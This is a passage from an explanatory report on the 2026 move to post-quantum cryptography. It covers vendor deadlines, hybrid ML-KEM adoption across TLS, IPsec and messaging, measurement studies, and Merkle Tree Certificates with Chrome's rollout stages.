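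The short announcement gives no intermediate dates or list of systems, and its one new example is Android 17, which will use ML-DSA signatures. According to The Quantum Insider's *Google Shortens Timeline for Quantum-Safe Encryption Transition* (2026), Google had not previously set an official date of its own and followed NIST's standards, which people generally took to mean a 2030 deadline. On that reading, the deadline moved up by only about a year, and the new priority for authentication was the larger change.

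Google set the 2029 deadline several days before either of the March papers appeared. Cloudflare later wrote that the advances in these papers had prompted the decision. That may be true of Google's own result, which the company must have known about by then, but it is less clear for Oratomic's. Adkins and Schmieg mention neither paper, and the factoring estimates they cite are for RSA, not elliptic curves.

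The security expert Bruce Schneier doesn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near 2029, but he called Google's target a good move. He argues that crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without redesigning the system, "is always a good thing" (Schneier, 2026). A company can therefore have sound reasons for the deadline even if the early forecasts of Q-Day are wrong.

On 7 April, Cloudflare matched Google's 2029 deadline, citing both papers. It was more specific than Google, promising post-quantum encryption and authentication across its entire product range, with interim milestones from mid-2026 and no extra cost for customers on free plans. Cloudflare (2026) has since moved the deadline to 2027. But the company can't complete the change for its customers on its own, because browsers, applications and the customers' own servers also have to support the new signatures.

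In April the digital-rights group EFF explained to a general audience that the deadlines for preventing faked authentication and malware had moved up. The main focus until then had been protecting messages from later decryption, and that work was well under way.

### How other large operators responded

Microsoft moved its deadline the most. It had planned to finish in 2033, two years before most governments' deadline, according to iTnews' *Microsoft plans full quantum-resistant cryptography transition by 2033*. In June 2026 it moved the goal to 2029, citing advances in quantum research and US and French guidance to protect some high-risk systems as early as 2030. One version of the announcement, *Accelerating the quantum-safe timeline*, sets the goal for "critical products and services", but the version in Microsoft (2026) omits the word "critical", so it is unclear whether the company's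 non-critical products have the same deadline.

Microsoft ranks encryption above authentication. It lists network encryption first, stored data second and chains of trust, such as certificates and code signing, third. But it calls chains of trust the most complex part of the work, which agrees with Cloudflare's third premise.

AWS has kept the older order. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page puts the secrecy of customers' connections ahead of signatures, on the grounds that a future quantum computer can't compromise a past login. It promises to upgrade the authentication of ordinary sessions "in the fullness of time". The newest item on the page is from November 2025, so the page may predate Google's decision. But another AWS page, which mentions a certificate feature launched in March 2026, still calls recorded traffic the top priority.

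| Company | Announcement | Goal | Place of authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 March 2026 | Migrate by 2029 | A priority |
| Cloudflare | 7 April 2026 | Migrate all products by 2029, since moved to 2027 | Top priority |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | Migrate products and services by 2029, previously 2033 | Not ranked, but the most complex work |
| AWS | No company-wide date | Migrate ahead of regulators' deadlines | After encryption, except in long-lived devices |

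The companies disagree less about long-lived keys than about authentication in general. AWS also puts the keys at the root of a certificate chain ahead of ordinary logins. It differs from Cloudflare mainly on whether logins can wait, which depends on when Q-Day is expected. Amazon has since moved closer to the others on urgency. In December it joined Google, Microsoft, Apple, Cloudflare and others in supporting the US government's call to switch as soon as possible, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*.

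Even if these companies meet their 2029 deadlines, their customers may finish later. Ristić (2026) writes in *The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography* that vendors have to complete their transition before anyone else can start. In practice some customers can begin earlier, since Microsoft and others already support ML-DSA for private certificates. But if a hospital needs two years after its last supplier is ready, and that supplier finishes at the end of 2029, the hospital will still accept forgeable signatures until the end of 2031.

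## Post-quantum encryption on the internet in 2026

Web browsers have largely moved to post-quantum encryption. In early December 2026, 73% of connections from human users to Cloudflare used it, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Most other software is far behind, including mail servers, remote-access services and the web servers that companies run themselves.

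### Two key agreements in one handshake

Secure websites use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The browser and server agree on a key during its opening exchange, called the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, a post-quantum handshake almost always uses a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve key agreement, with ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes. It works like this:

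1. The browser makes two key pairs for this visit and sends both public keys in its first message. The X25519 key takes 32 bytes and the ML-KEM key takes 1,184.
2. The server makes its own X25519 key pair and combines its private key with the browser's public one to get a secret. It then uses the browser's ML-KEM key to produce another secret and a sealed copy of it.
3. The server replies with its 32-byte X25519 public key and the sealed copy, which takes 1,088 bytes.
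4. The browser works out the X25519 secret from the server's public key and opens the sealed copy with its ML-KEM private key.

Both sides now have the same two 32-byte secrets. They join the secrets end to end and put the 64 bytes through a hash-based function, which produces the AES keys for the rest of the visit.

An attacker needs both secrets to compute those keys. A CRQC could recover the X25519 secret from a recording, but the ML-KEM secret would still have 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, too many to try. Someone who found a flaw in ML-KEM but had no CRQC would lack the X25519 secret.

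The browser doesn't know in advance whether a server supports the hybrid, so it also lists older methods and usually includes a separate X25519 key for them. A server without ML-KEM uses that key, and the visitor notices no difference. This let browser makers turn on the hybrid without waiting for every website to support it.

Continued support for the old key agreement also leaves room for a downgrade attack, in which someone on the route forces two parties that support the new cryptography to fall back on the old. Goldberg and Voci warn that a system is vulnerable to this as long as it accepts a classical-only handshake. In TLS 1.3 the danger mostly begins on Q-Day, because the server's signature covers the opening messages and an attacker who changed them would have to forge that signature. Operators can therefore keep the old key agreement for old browsers for now, but they have to turn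 it off eventually. That may be slow. Researchers found a serious flaw in SSL 3.0, an early version of the protocol, in 2014, but many servers kept it on for compatibility and it took years to disappear.

### What the extra bytes cost

The hybrid adds 2,272 bytes to a handshake, about a thousandth of a two-megabyte web page. The increase matters more for a sensor that connects only to send a short reading. The hybrid also makes the browser's first message too large for a single network packet, which usually carries about 1,400 bytes. Some older network equipment was designed for a first message that fit in one packet, and dropped connections when it didn't.

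Post-quantum encryption slows connections only slightly. Google found that Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, increased the median handshake time in desktop Chrome by 4%, or 4 milliseconds on a 100-millisecond handshake. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported no meaningful delay and no compatibility problems in more than two billion handshakes with popular websites, made from 11 places around the world. The study's scanners ran in cloud data centres, whereas Google measured its users' own computers, so slow home and mobile connections may still have a slight delay.

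Some earlier tests gave much worse results. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (Mallick, Kundu and Kompella, 2026) cites research in which post-quantum algorithms made TLS handshakes 1% to 300% slower, depending on the combination. Those tests replaced the signatures as well as the key agreement, so they don't show that post-quantum key agreement alone slows handshakes much.

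### How much browser traffic uses it

Cloudflare's servers have supported post-quantum encryption since 2022, so the share of visits that use it depends on visitors' software. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132 among the browsers that support the hybrid key exchange. Browsers usually update themselves, so most people got it without doing anything.

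Under 3% of traffic from Cloudflare's visitors used post-quantum encryption at the start of 2024. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the share of human traffic using it passed half in the last week of October 2025. The share was over 60% in February 2026, over 65% on 7 April and over two-thirds by the end of April. It reached about 70% in late September and 73% in early December.

The share's growth has slowed from about two percentage points a month between early 2024 and October 2025 to about one a month between April and December 2026. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. Reaching 100% will probably take longer, because the remaining visitors are more likely to have old devices that no longer get updates.

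The percentage covers human traffic, so it excludes traffic between programs, such as a shop's stock system ordering from a supplier. Those programs get post-quantum encryption when their developers update the cryptographic library they use. Several common libraries now turn on the hybrid by default, including OpenSSL from version 3.5 and Go's standard library from version 1.24. A program built on an older version will keep using classical key agreement until somebody updates it, which may take years for a neglected internal system.

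### Between Cloudflare and the customer's server

Cloudflare's figure also covers only the part of the route between visitors and Cloudflare. Cloudflare can send visitors stored copies of pages that are the same for everyone. For anything else, it opens a separate connection to the customer's own server, called the origin, and that connection may use different cryptography.

The pages most worth recording are often those that Cloudflare can't store, such as a patient's test results or a bank balance, so it has to fetch them from the origin. If the connection to the origin is classical, an adversary could record the page there, even if the visitor's browser used the hybrid.

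Few origins support the hybrid, though the number is growing quickly. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) put the share at about 10% in February, up from less than 1% at the start of 2025. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) put it at about 15% by late September. The scans cover only origins that support TLS 1.3, so the share of all origins is lower.

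GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the 70% browser figure counts requests, so busy sites weigh more, while the 15% origin figure counts each server once. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the share of visits that lose their protection halfway. The 15% of origins could handle most of the traffic that reaches origins if they belong to the busiest sites, or almost none if they belong to quiet ones.

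An origin may also support the hybrid but prefer a classical method. Cloudflare used to prefer post-quantum connections to its customers' servers only if they opted in. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (September 2026) describes a system that tests what each origin supports and starts with the most secure method available. Cloudflare says it handles 45 billion connections a day. Customers no longer need to change a setting at Cloudflare, but an origin with outdated software still can't use the hybrid.

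### What independent scans found

Two independent studies found the hybrid X25519MLKEM768 on about half of the websites they scanned, mostly because of a few hosting companies. Wickramasinghe and colleagues scanned popular domains three times between July 2025 and March 2026. Of 684,494 domains, 49.22% used the hybrid by default. Their scanner used only TLS 1.3, so it could not connect to sites limited to older versions of TLS.

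Nearly 70% of the post-quantum deployment they found came from Cloudflare and Fastly, another company that delivers websites for its customers. Only about 15% of domains had the hybrid for some other reason. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (June 2026) had similar results. It found the hybrid on 49.3% of domains, with Cloudflare responsible for 35.93% and a group including Amazon, Akamai and Google for another 4.69%. Less than 9% of domains had it by another route.

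Wickramasinghe and colleagues also compared adoption with the post-quantum policies of eight countries. The differences they observed did not match national deadlines or the sectors that governments had named as priorities. So far, a website's choice of hosting company seems to matter more than the policy of the country it operates in.

Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), from the security-ratings company Bitsight, got much lower figures in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* by scanning numerical internet addresses instead of domain names. They tried 10,000 addresses for each of seven services. Of the 8,960 web servers that answered, 816 (9.1%) used the hybrid. The share was 7.4% for directory servers, which hold information such as staff accounts, and below 1% for the mail services tested. Only one of 8,602 servers for Microsoft's remote-desktop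 protocol used it.

The 9.1% figure for web servers is probably too low. The address scan apparently didn't name a website, and a server that hosts many sites may not complete a handshake without a name. When Haque and colleagues scanned 11,048 Cloudflare addresses, 10,385 returned no key agreement, although Cloudflare Research's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement* lists the hybrid as enabled on essentially every domain the company serves. The scan was also probably several months old when the paper appeared in November, because the paper quotes lower Cloudflare figures than the company had published in February. Mail servers usually answer without a website's name, so the low figures for mail are more convincing.

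About 17% of technology companies had at least one web server with the hybrid, but the legal and healthcare sectors had almost none. This gap is more worrying than the overall figure because legal and healthcare records can need protection for decades. The scan mainly tested servers that organisations run themselves, so it may have missed some hospitals and law firms that protect their public websites through Cloudflare or a similar company.

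The hybrid works only with TLS 1.3, so many servers need a larger upgrade before they can use it. About 43% of successful connections across the seven services didn't negotiate TLS 1.3, though some of those servers may support it. Organisations with the hybrid tended to be larger, but small ones that adopted it were just as likely as large ones to use it on all their servers.

| What the measurement counts | Share with post-quantum key agreement | Date |
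|---|---|---|
| Human traffic to Cloudflare | Over 65% | 7 April 2026 |
| Human traffic to Cloudflare | 73% | Early December 2026 |
| Cloudflare customers' origins that support TLS 1.3 | About 10% | February 2026 |
| Cloudflare customers' origins that support TLS 1.3 | About 15% | Late September 2026 |
| 684,494 popular domains | 49.22% | Scans up to March 2026 |
| Domains in a separate study | 49.3% | June 2026 |
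| 8,960 web-server addresses | 9.1% | Published November 2026 |
| Mail-server addresses | 0.45% to 0.64% | Published November 2026 |

### Cloudflare's encryption by product

Cloudflare publishes a status page that groups its products by the kind of connection they use. By September 2026 every kind had at least some post-quantum key agreement, but several also depended on equipment or software that Cloudflare doesn't control:

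| Connection | Post-quantum key agreement | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor to Cloudflare | Available | A browser or app that supports the hybrid |
| Cloudflare's internal network | Mostly in place | Nothing |
| Cloudflare to a customer's origin | Available | A server that supports the hybrid |
| Cloudflare Tunnel, from a customer's origin | Available | Cloudflare's program on the server |
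| Cloudflare One Client, from a user's device | Available | Cloudflare's program on the device |
| Cloudflare One Appliance, from an office | Available | Cloudflare's appliance |
| IPsec tunnel, from an office | Available | A compatible router or firewall |
| E-mail to and from other providers | Available | A mail server that supports the hybrid |

The internal network is the only entry Cloudflare can finish alone, and some services there still need upgrading. Tunnel, the One Client and the One Appliance are easier to migrate than the rest because Cloudflare supplies the software at both ends.

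Tunnel also helps customers whose server software is too old to support the hybrid. They can install Cloudflare's program on the same machine, and it sends the traffic to Cloudflare over a post-quantum connection. Traffic between the old software and the program stays on the machine, where an adversary on the internet can't record it.

A product listed as "available" may not use post-quantum encryption on every connection. When Cloudflare Gateway, which filters employees' web traffic, inspects a secure page, it uses one connection to the employee and another to the website. The employee's connection may be post-quantum while the website's is classical. For e-mail, Cloudflare uses the hybrid when the other mail server offers it, as Google Workspace does, and otherwise falls back on classical key agreement. Under 1% of the mail servers in Bitsight's scan used the hybrid, so the fallback will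 happen often, though large providers handle a far larger share of mail than their share of servers.

### SSH and messaging

SSH, the remote-login protocol, adopted post-quantum key agreement early. OpenSSH, its most widely used implementation, has preferred a hybrid by default since 2022. Its first default hybrid combined X25519 with NTRU Prime, another lattice-based design, because NIST had not yet finished ML-KEM. In April 2025 OpenSSH switched its default to a hybrid with ML-KEM, and later that year it began warning users when a connection had no post-quantum key agreement. Routers and industrial equipment often run old SSH software, so even an up-to-date laptop may have to use classical key agreement to connect to them.

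Messaging apps can't rely on a live handshake as websites do, because the recipient may be offline when someone starts a conversation. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, therefore stores users' public keys on its server in advance. In September 2023 it added Kyber keys alongside the elliptic-curve ones. The sender's phone uses both kinds to create the first message key, so an adversary who recorded the conversation would have to break both Kyber and the elliptic-curve encryption to read it.

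If the security of a years-long conversation depended only on the first key exchange, someone who stole the keys from a phone could keep reading later messages. Signal and Apple's iMessage therefore keep mixing in new secrets. Apple introduced a post-quantum version of this for iMessage in early 2024. It refreshes the post-quantum part about every 50 messages and at least once a week, because refreshing it with every message would use too much data. Signal originally refreshed only the elliptic-curve part, but in October 2025 it announced a post-quantum refresh that sends the large keys in small pieces across many messages.

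Signal and Apple could make these changes quickly because each writes the software at both ends. No single company has that control over e-mail, since a message often passes between providers that update their servers separately.

### Why IPsec fell behind TLS

Companies often connect their offices and data centres through IPsec, a protocol that encrypts all the traffic between two networks and is a common basis for virtual private networks (VPNs). An IPsec tunnel with post-quantum encryption protects everything inside it, including data from old programs that can't use ML-KEM themselves, from someone recording the traffic. Goldberg and Voci recommend this kind of bulk protection for organisations that haven't yet upgraded every application.

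A full specification for using hybrid ML-KEM in IPsec appeared only in late 2025, about four years after hybrid post-quantum key agreement reached TLS. Cloudflare (2026) attributes part of the delay to the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution (QKD), which uses quantum physics to send keys over a dedicated link. QKD needs special hardware at both ends, so it can't protect ordinary internet connections on a large scale. It also doesn't authenticate the two sides. British, German and US security agencies have warned against relying on QKD alone.

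A gap in an IPsec standard is a more direct explanation. RFC 9370, published in 2023, allowed two devices to add up to seven key exchanges to the classical one, but it didn't specify which algorithms to use. Vendors chose their own, including some that NIST had not standardised, so two firewalls could both offer post-quantum encryption but be unable to use it with each other. In April 2026 Cloudflare's service still couldn't make a post-quantum connection to equipment from Palo Alto Networks, which had released its version before the ML-KEM specification existed.

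TLS developers also used unfinished designs. Google and Cloudflare ran experiments with hybrids before NIST had a standard, and browsers later used a version based on a draft of Kyber, which Cloudflare Research now lists as obsolete. But a few companies make the main browsers and handle a large share of web traffic, so they could agree on a design, test it on millions of connections and replace it in a routine update. IPsec, by contrast, often runs on routers and firewalls from many vendors, and the companies that own them may postpone updates for fear of disconnecting an office.

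These companies did more than governments to make X25519MLKEM768 the common choice. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that official recommendations differ considerably. Australia and the United States prefer the larger ML-KEM-1024 and permit hybrids without recommending them, while France and Germany recommend hybrids and also list other algorithms. Websites nevertheless settled almost entirely on X25519MLKEM768, which makes connections between countries easier, but a serious flaw in ML-KEM would affect nearly all post-quantum web traffic at once.

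The new IPsec specification also combines classical key agreement with ML-KEM. The two devices run the classical exchange first and use its result to encrypt the ML-KEM exchange. They then mix both secrets into the keys for the tunnel. The process needs more messages than the TLS version, but this makes little difference for a tunnel that stays open for hours.

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare made this hybrid available to all its IPsec customers and confirmed that it worked with certain Cisco routers and Fortinet firewalls. Customers with those models need only a software update. In September Cloudflare was still working to protect its IPsec service against downgrade attacks.

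Some other VPNs avoid the problem because they already use TLS to agree on keys. Cloudflare's One Client does this, as does the widely used open-source program OpenVPN, which can get the hybrid by updating its cryptographic library.

### Google Cloud's 2027 target

Google Cloud, which rents computing power and storage to other organisations, published a roadmap on 12 August 2026 with a separate deadline for protecting traffic that attackers could record now and decrypt later (HNDL). Google Cloud aims to finish protecting customers against this threat by the end of 2027, a year before its targets for signatures and key management (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*).

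Much of the migration to post-quantum encryption was complete by 2026. Google had moved its internal traffic to it in 2025, and google.com and the addresses that programs use to reach Google's services offered hybrid ML-KEM. Google Cloud's load balancers, which distribute visitors' connections among a customer's servers, also supported it, but Google initially left it off by default so that customers could test it without disrupting their applications. Cloudflare turned it on by default, which also protected customers who didn't know to look for it.

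Google planned to upgrade Cloud VPN and Interconnect, its services for linking a company's network to Google's, during 2026 and 2027. IT Brief New Zealand also lists remote login, command-line tools and the libraries that customers build into their programs in the phase that ends in 2027. These matter for HNDL because companies use them to copy databases and backups to Google.

Google can't complete this phase by itself, because customers have to update the software on their machines before it can use a post-quantum handshake. A backup program with an old library will keep using classical key agreement after 2027, even if every Google server supports the hybrid.

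## Post-quantum certificates and signatures

By late 2026 most browser traffic used post-quantum encryption, but websites still proved their identity with RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Westerbaan's March slides, *Let's stay encrypted* (2026), sum up the deployment of post-quantum certificates on the web as "nothing". A trial of a new kind of certificate was already running, but it used classical signatures.

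Authentication lags partly because nobody can forge a signature until Q-Day, so a website that switches early gains no security before then and gets slower connections, because post-quantum signatures are large. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) says this makes websites hard to persuade, and proposes a redesign that would reduce the overhead of the new certificates enough to turn them on for everyone before Q-Day. The redesign needs the cooperation of many more organisations than post-quantum encryption did.

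### Five signatures and two keys

The smallest of ML-DSA's three sizes, ML-DSA-44, has signatures of 2,420 bytes and public keys of 1,312 bytes. Signatures and public keys for the elliptic curve P-256 are only 64 bytes each.

A typical web handshake contains five signatures. For three of them, the server signs the opening messages, an intermediate authority signs the server's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's certificate. Each certificate also contains a public key.

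The last two signatures come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Chrome, Safari and Firefox accept a certificate only if it has signatures from at least two of these logs, so that domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2025 several such certificates turned up for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service, apparently issued by accident.

| Part of the handshake | Signatures | Public keys | Bytes with P-256 | Bytes with ML-DSA-44 |
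|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's signature over the opening messages | 1 | 0 | 64 | 2,420 |
| Server's certificate | 1 | 1 | 128 | 3,732 |
| Intermediate authority's certificate | 1 | 1 | 128 | 3,732 |
| Two transparency logs | 2 | 0 | 128 | 4,840 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 448 | 14,724 |

An extra 14,000 bytes is negligible when streaming a film, but it matters for a short connection, such as an app checking for new messages. A server usually sends about ten packets, or roughly 14,000 bytes, and then waits for confirmation that they arrived. With ML-DSA-44, the signatures and keys alone would use up that allowance, so the app would often have to wait for another round trip. On a mobile connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, that adds a tenth of a second to a request that may fetch only a few hundred bytes.

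Some connections would fail. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, cites Cloudflare research in which a meaningful share of connections failed once the handshake exceeded about 10,000 bytes, and the rest slowed down.

Leaving out the intermediate certificate would not save enough space. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that the signature on the server's certificate and the two log signatures would still take 7,260 bytes. The logs would also grow, because they store a key and a signature for every certificate.

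### How Merkle Tree Certificates work

Benjamin and colleagues at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the firm Geomys are writing the specification for a replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's protocols. MTCs replace most of the signatures with hashes.

Suppose an authority issues four certificates, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's results together and C's and D's together. It hashes those two results together to get a single value, called the tree head, and signs it, so one signature covers all four certificates.

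To prove that C belongs to the tree, a website sends the certificate with two hashes, D's and the combined one for A and B. The browser hashes C, combines the result with the other two and checks that it gets the tree head. Any change to C would give a different head. To get a false certificate accepted, an attacker would have to break the hash function, which a CRQC would not do.

Proving that a certificate is in a tree of *n* certificates takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes of 32 bytes each. The proof is 512 bytes (16 hashes) for a tree of 65,536 certificates and 736 bytes (23 hashes) for a tree of 8 million.

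The full process works like this:

1. A website requests a certificate, and the authority checks that the website controls its domain, as it does today.
2. The authority adds the certificate's details to its own public log, which is one large tree that keeps growing.
3. The authority signs the current state of the tree. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the log is in order and add their signatures.
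4. From time to time, one state of the tree becomes a landmark. The browser's maker verifies it and sends it to browsers in the background.
5. The website downloads a short certificate with a proof that leads to that landmark.
6. When someone visits, the browser tells the server which landmarks it holds. The server replies with the matching certificate and signs the opening messages.

The handshake then contains one signature, one public key and one proof. With ML-DSA-44 and a proof of about 750 bytes, these total about 4,500 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 bytes in an ordinary post-quantum handshake.

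Let's Encrypt says this handshake is smaller than today's, and Cloudflare expects the same. But it is larger if you count only the keys, signatures and proof, since P-256 keys and signatures take only about 450 bytes for the whole chain. The real difference is smaller because today's certificates also contain names, dates and web addresses, and many use larger RSA keys. Even so, a handshake with ML-DSA may well be larger than today's.

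The browser must already hold the right landmark. If it has been offline for too long, or if the website's certificate is too new to be covered by a landmark, the server sends a longer certificate that includes the signatures from step 3. Two ML-DSA-44 signatures, one from the authority and one from a cosigner, would add 4,840 bytes and roughly double the total, although Let's Encrypt describes this fallback as "slightly larger". A server therefore needs both kinds of MTC, plus a classical certificate for browsers that don't support MTCs. Programs that can't receive landmarks, perhaps including many apps and payment terminals, would always need the longer kind.

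MTCs also make the logs harder to bypass. Today an authority issues a certificate and then submits it to a log, but an MTC can't exist outside its authority's log. The log stores only a hash of each public key, so its entries don't grow when websites switch to ML-DSA. Operators can also delete entries that expired long ago.

### The Chrome and Cloudflare trial

Cloudflare and Google's Chrome team announced a trial of Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) in October 2025. Cloudflare isn't a certificate authority that browsers trust, and becoming one takes years, so for every MTC it issued, it also published an ordinary certificate from a trusted authority with the same details. Chrome's servers compared the two before sending any landmark to users. This kept users safe if Cloudflare made a mistake, but it limited the trial to classical signatures.

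Valenta reported on the trial in *MTC experiment early results*, presented at an IETF meeting on 16 March 2026. The trial covered 1,000 domains and half the users of a recent test version of Chrome. New landmarks came out every hour, and certificates lasted seven days.

| Measurement | MTC | Ordinary certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Median connection time | 105 ms | 116 ms |
| Connection time at the 90th percentile | 348 ms | 380 ms |

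Only 0.5% to 1.5% of browsers had outdated landmarks, and most browsers got new ones within a day. Network equipment between the browser and the server caused no trouble, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate. Post-quantum encryption had a worse start, because its larger opening message made some equipment drop connections.

The trial is good evidence that browsers can keep up with landmarks, although people who run test versions of Chrome probably keep their software more up to date than most users do. It is weaker evidence about speed, because both kinds of certificate used small classical signatures. With ML-DSA-44, each handshake would be about 3,600 bytes larger than in the trial. It would still fit within the first ten packets, so the extra size shouldn't add a round trip, but it could reduce the 11-millisecond gain.

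### Who has to change and in what order

A website can't adopt a post-quantum certificate until a long chain of other organisations is ready. Some of them can work at the same time, but each depends at least partly on those above it:

| Who | What they have to do | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Specify the certificates and how TLS uses them | Standard for ML-DSA certificates finished, MTCs in draft |
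| Makers of hardware security modules | Support ML-DSA keys | In transition |
| Certificate authorities | Issue the new certificates | Let's Encrypt aims for production in 2027 |
| Transparency logs | Help run and check public MTC logs | Chrome plans to invite operators in early 2027 |
| Root stores | Set requirements and add post-quantum authorities | Chrome plans to admit more authorities from the third quarter of 2027 |
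| Browsers | Accept the certificates and receive landmarks | Trial in Chrome |
| Servers | Install new software, keys and certificates | Support spreading through common libraries |

**Standards.** The IETF's PLANTS group is responsible for MTCs. Its charter, in *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, requires two independent, interoperable implementations before the group submits a specification for approval. The group had planned to submit the MTC specification in November 2026, but on 24 November the IETF still listed it as a working document, at version 08. A companion document due in July was also unfinished. The delay is short so far, but certificate authorities and browser makers are already building software for a format that can still change.

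Engineers also have to agree on an algorithm. Westerbaan lists 45 variants of ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and hybrids that a software library might offer. He prefers a hybrid of ML-DSA-44 and P-256 but sees no consensus for it, so he reluctantly calls ML-DSA-44 alone "the safest bet" for compatibility. He argues that this adds little risk, because the web already depends on ML-KEM, which also uses lattices. He adds that an authority can replace a weakened certificate, whereas recorded traffic has to stay secret for good. But browsers currently pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which weakens the first argument. If somebody broke ML-DSA before Q-Day, a certificate that used it alone would have no elliptic curve as a backup.

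Certificate authorities keep their private keys in tamper-resistant devices called **hardware security modules**. Goldberg and Voci report that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists both the modules and certificate authorities among the products where post-quantum cryptography isn't yet widely available. According to slides from transparency.dev, Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) make slow modules less of a problem because one signature covers a whole batch of certificates.

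**Certificate authorities.** In June, Let's Encrypt chose Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) as its route to post-quantum certificates. It aimed to open a test service in late 2026 and a production one in 2027. Its choice matters a great deal because it issued 54.4% of public web certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026). Subscribers will get the new certificates free through the same automated system, though some of the programs that request them will need updates.

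Commercial certificate authorities face a bigger change than a new signature algorithm. *How Google's Merkle Tree Certificates Reshape Web Trust* (Trzupek, 2026), written for the certificate authority DigiCert, describes Chrome's plan as a fundamental redesign of how authorities issue certificates and how browsers check them.

**Root stores and browsers.** A root store is the list of authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that Chrome has "no immediate plan" to add authorities that use ML-DSA in the existing certificate format. *Post-Quantum-Crypto Roadmap*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, reported that no other root store accepted them at the time. A company can use such certificates on its own network, but not on a public website.

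Chrome plans to introduce Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) in stages. In the first quarter of 2027, it intends to invite established Certificate Transparency log operators to help launch public MTCs, because they already run similar systems reliably. In the third quarter, it intends to open a separate MTC-only root store to more certificate authorities. The existing root store will continue alongside it.

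The most widely used browser and the largest certificate authority both back one design, which should speed up adoption, much as agreement on a single hybrid did for encryption. But this also puts the schedule at risk, because Chrome has no other post-quantum certificate ready for public websites if MTCs have problems. Let's Encrypt is also following the standards for ordinary ML-DSA certificates, which would give it an alternative, but with a 14,724-byte handshake.

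Server software has to choose between a classical and a post-quantum certificate for each visitor. Much of the support will come through routine updates. The April 2026 version of BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, and version 1.27 of the Go programming language, due in August, both include ML-DSA signatures.

### Why supporting the new algorithms is not enough

Even if an online shop has installed a post-quantum certificate, its customers' browsers still accept classical ones, because many other websites have nothing else. An attacker with a CRQC can therefore carry out a downgrade attack by forging a classical certificate in the shop's name, and the browser cannot detect that the real shop has a post-quantum one.

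In the 2014 POODLE attack, an attacker between the client and the server could similarly force a connection back to SSL 3.0, which many servers had left enabled for old software, and exploit its weaknesses. Goldberg and Voci use this case to argue that a migration isn't finished until the old cryptography is disabled.

A private system can switch it off as soon as both ends are ready. The public web can't, because a browser that refused all classical certificates today would be unable to open any ordinary secure website. Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026), in *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap*, divide Chrome's transition into four stages:

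1. Chrome accepts post-quantum certificates as well as classical ones. This gives no protection against a CRQC.
2. Individual websites can tell Chrome to accept only post-quantum certificates from them.
3. Chrome trusts only authorities that sign with post-quantum algorithms, but a website may still have a classical key of its own.
4. Every website must have a post-quantum key.

The stage 2 rule copies HSTS, which lets a website tell browsers to use only secure connections. Cloudflare calls the new version "PQ HSTS". The website sends the instruction with a page, and the browser remembers it for a set time, such as a year. Google plans to offer websites this kind of opt-in protection in the third quarter of 2027.

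The rule can't protect a browser's first visit to a website, because the browser hasn't yet received the instruction. Browser makers could ship a list of websites that require post-quantum certificates, but the list would become too long as more websites joined. The rule is also risky for website owners. If a shop turns it on and then moves to a hosting company without post-quantum certificates, the rule could lock out returning customers until the year is up. Benjamin and DeBlasio therefore regard the rule as a stopgap.

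The IETF's *PQC Continuity* (2026) proposes a variant in which the server makes the commitment during the TLS handshake. This would also require no change to certificate authorities. But the browser has no commitment stored until it has connected once, so the first visit stays exposed.

Stage 3 gives much better protection because the browser no longer trusts any authority that could have signed a forged classical certificate. Websites that still have classical keys remain vulnerable, but an attacker has to break each website's own key, whereas before stage 3 breaking one authority's key is enough to impersonate every website. For the owner of a slow-clock machine that breaks 36 keys a year, this would remove most of the value of attacking the web's certificates.

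Stage 3 could also come much sooner than stage 4, which Benjamin and DeBlasio expect to take "a very, very long time". The web has only hundreds of certificate authorities, and an authority can put a post-quantum signature on a website's existing classical key without the owner doing anything. For old servers that can hold only one certificate, the authority could place the post-quantum signature in an extra field of the classical certificate, which new browsers would read and old ones would ignore.

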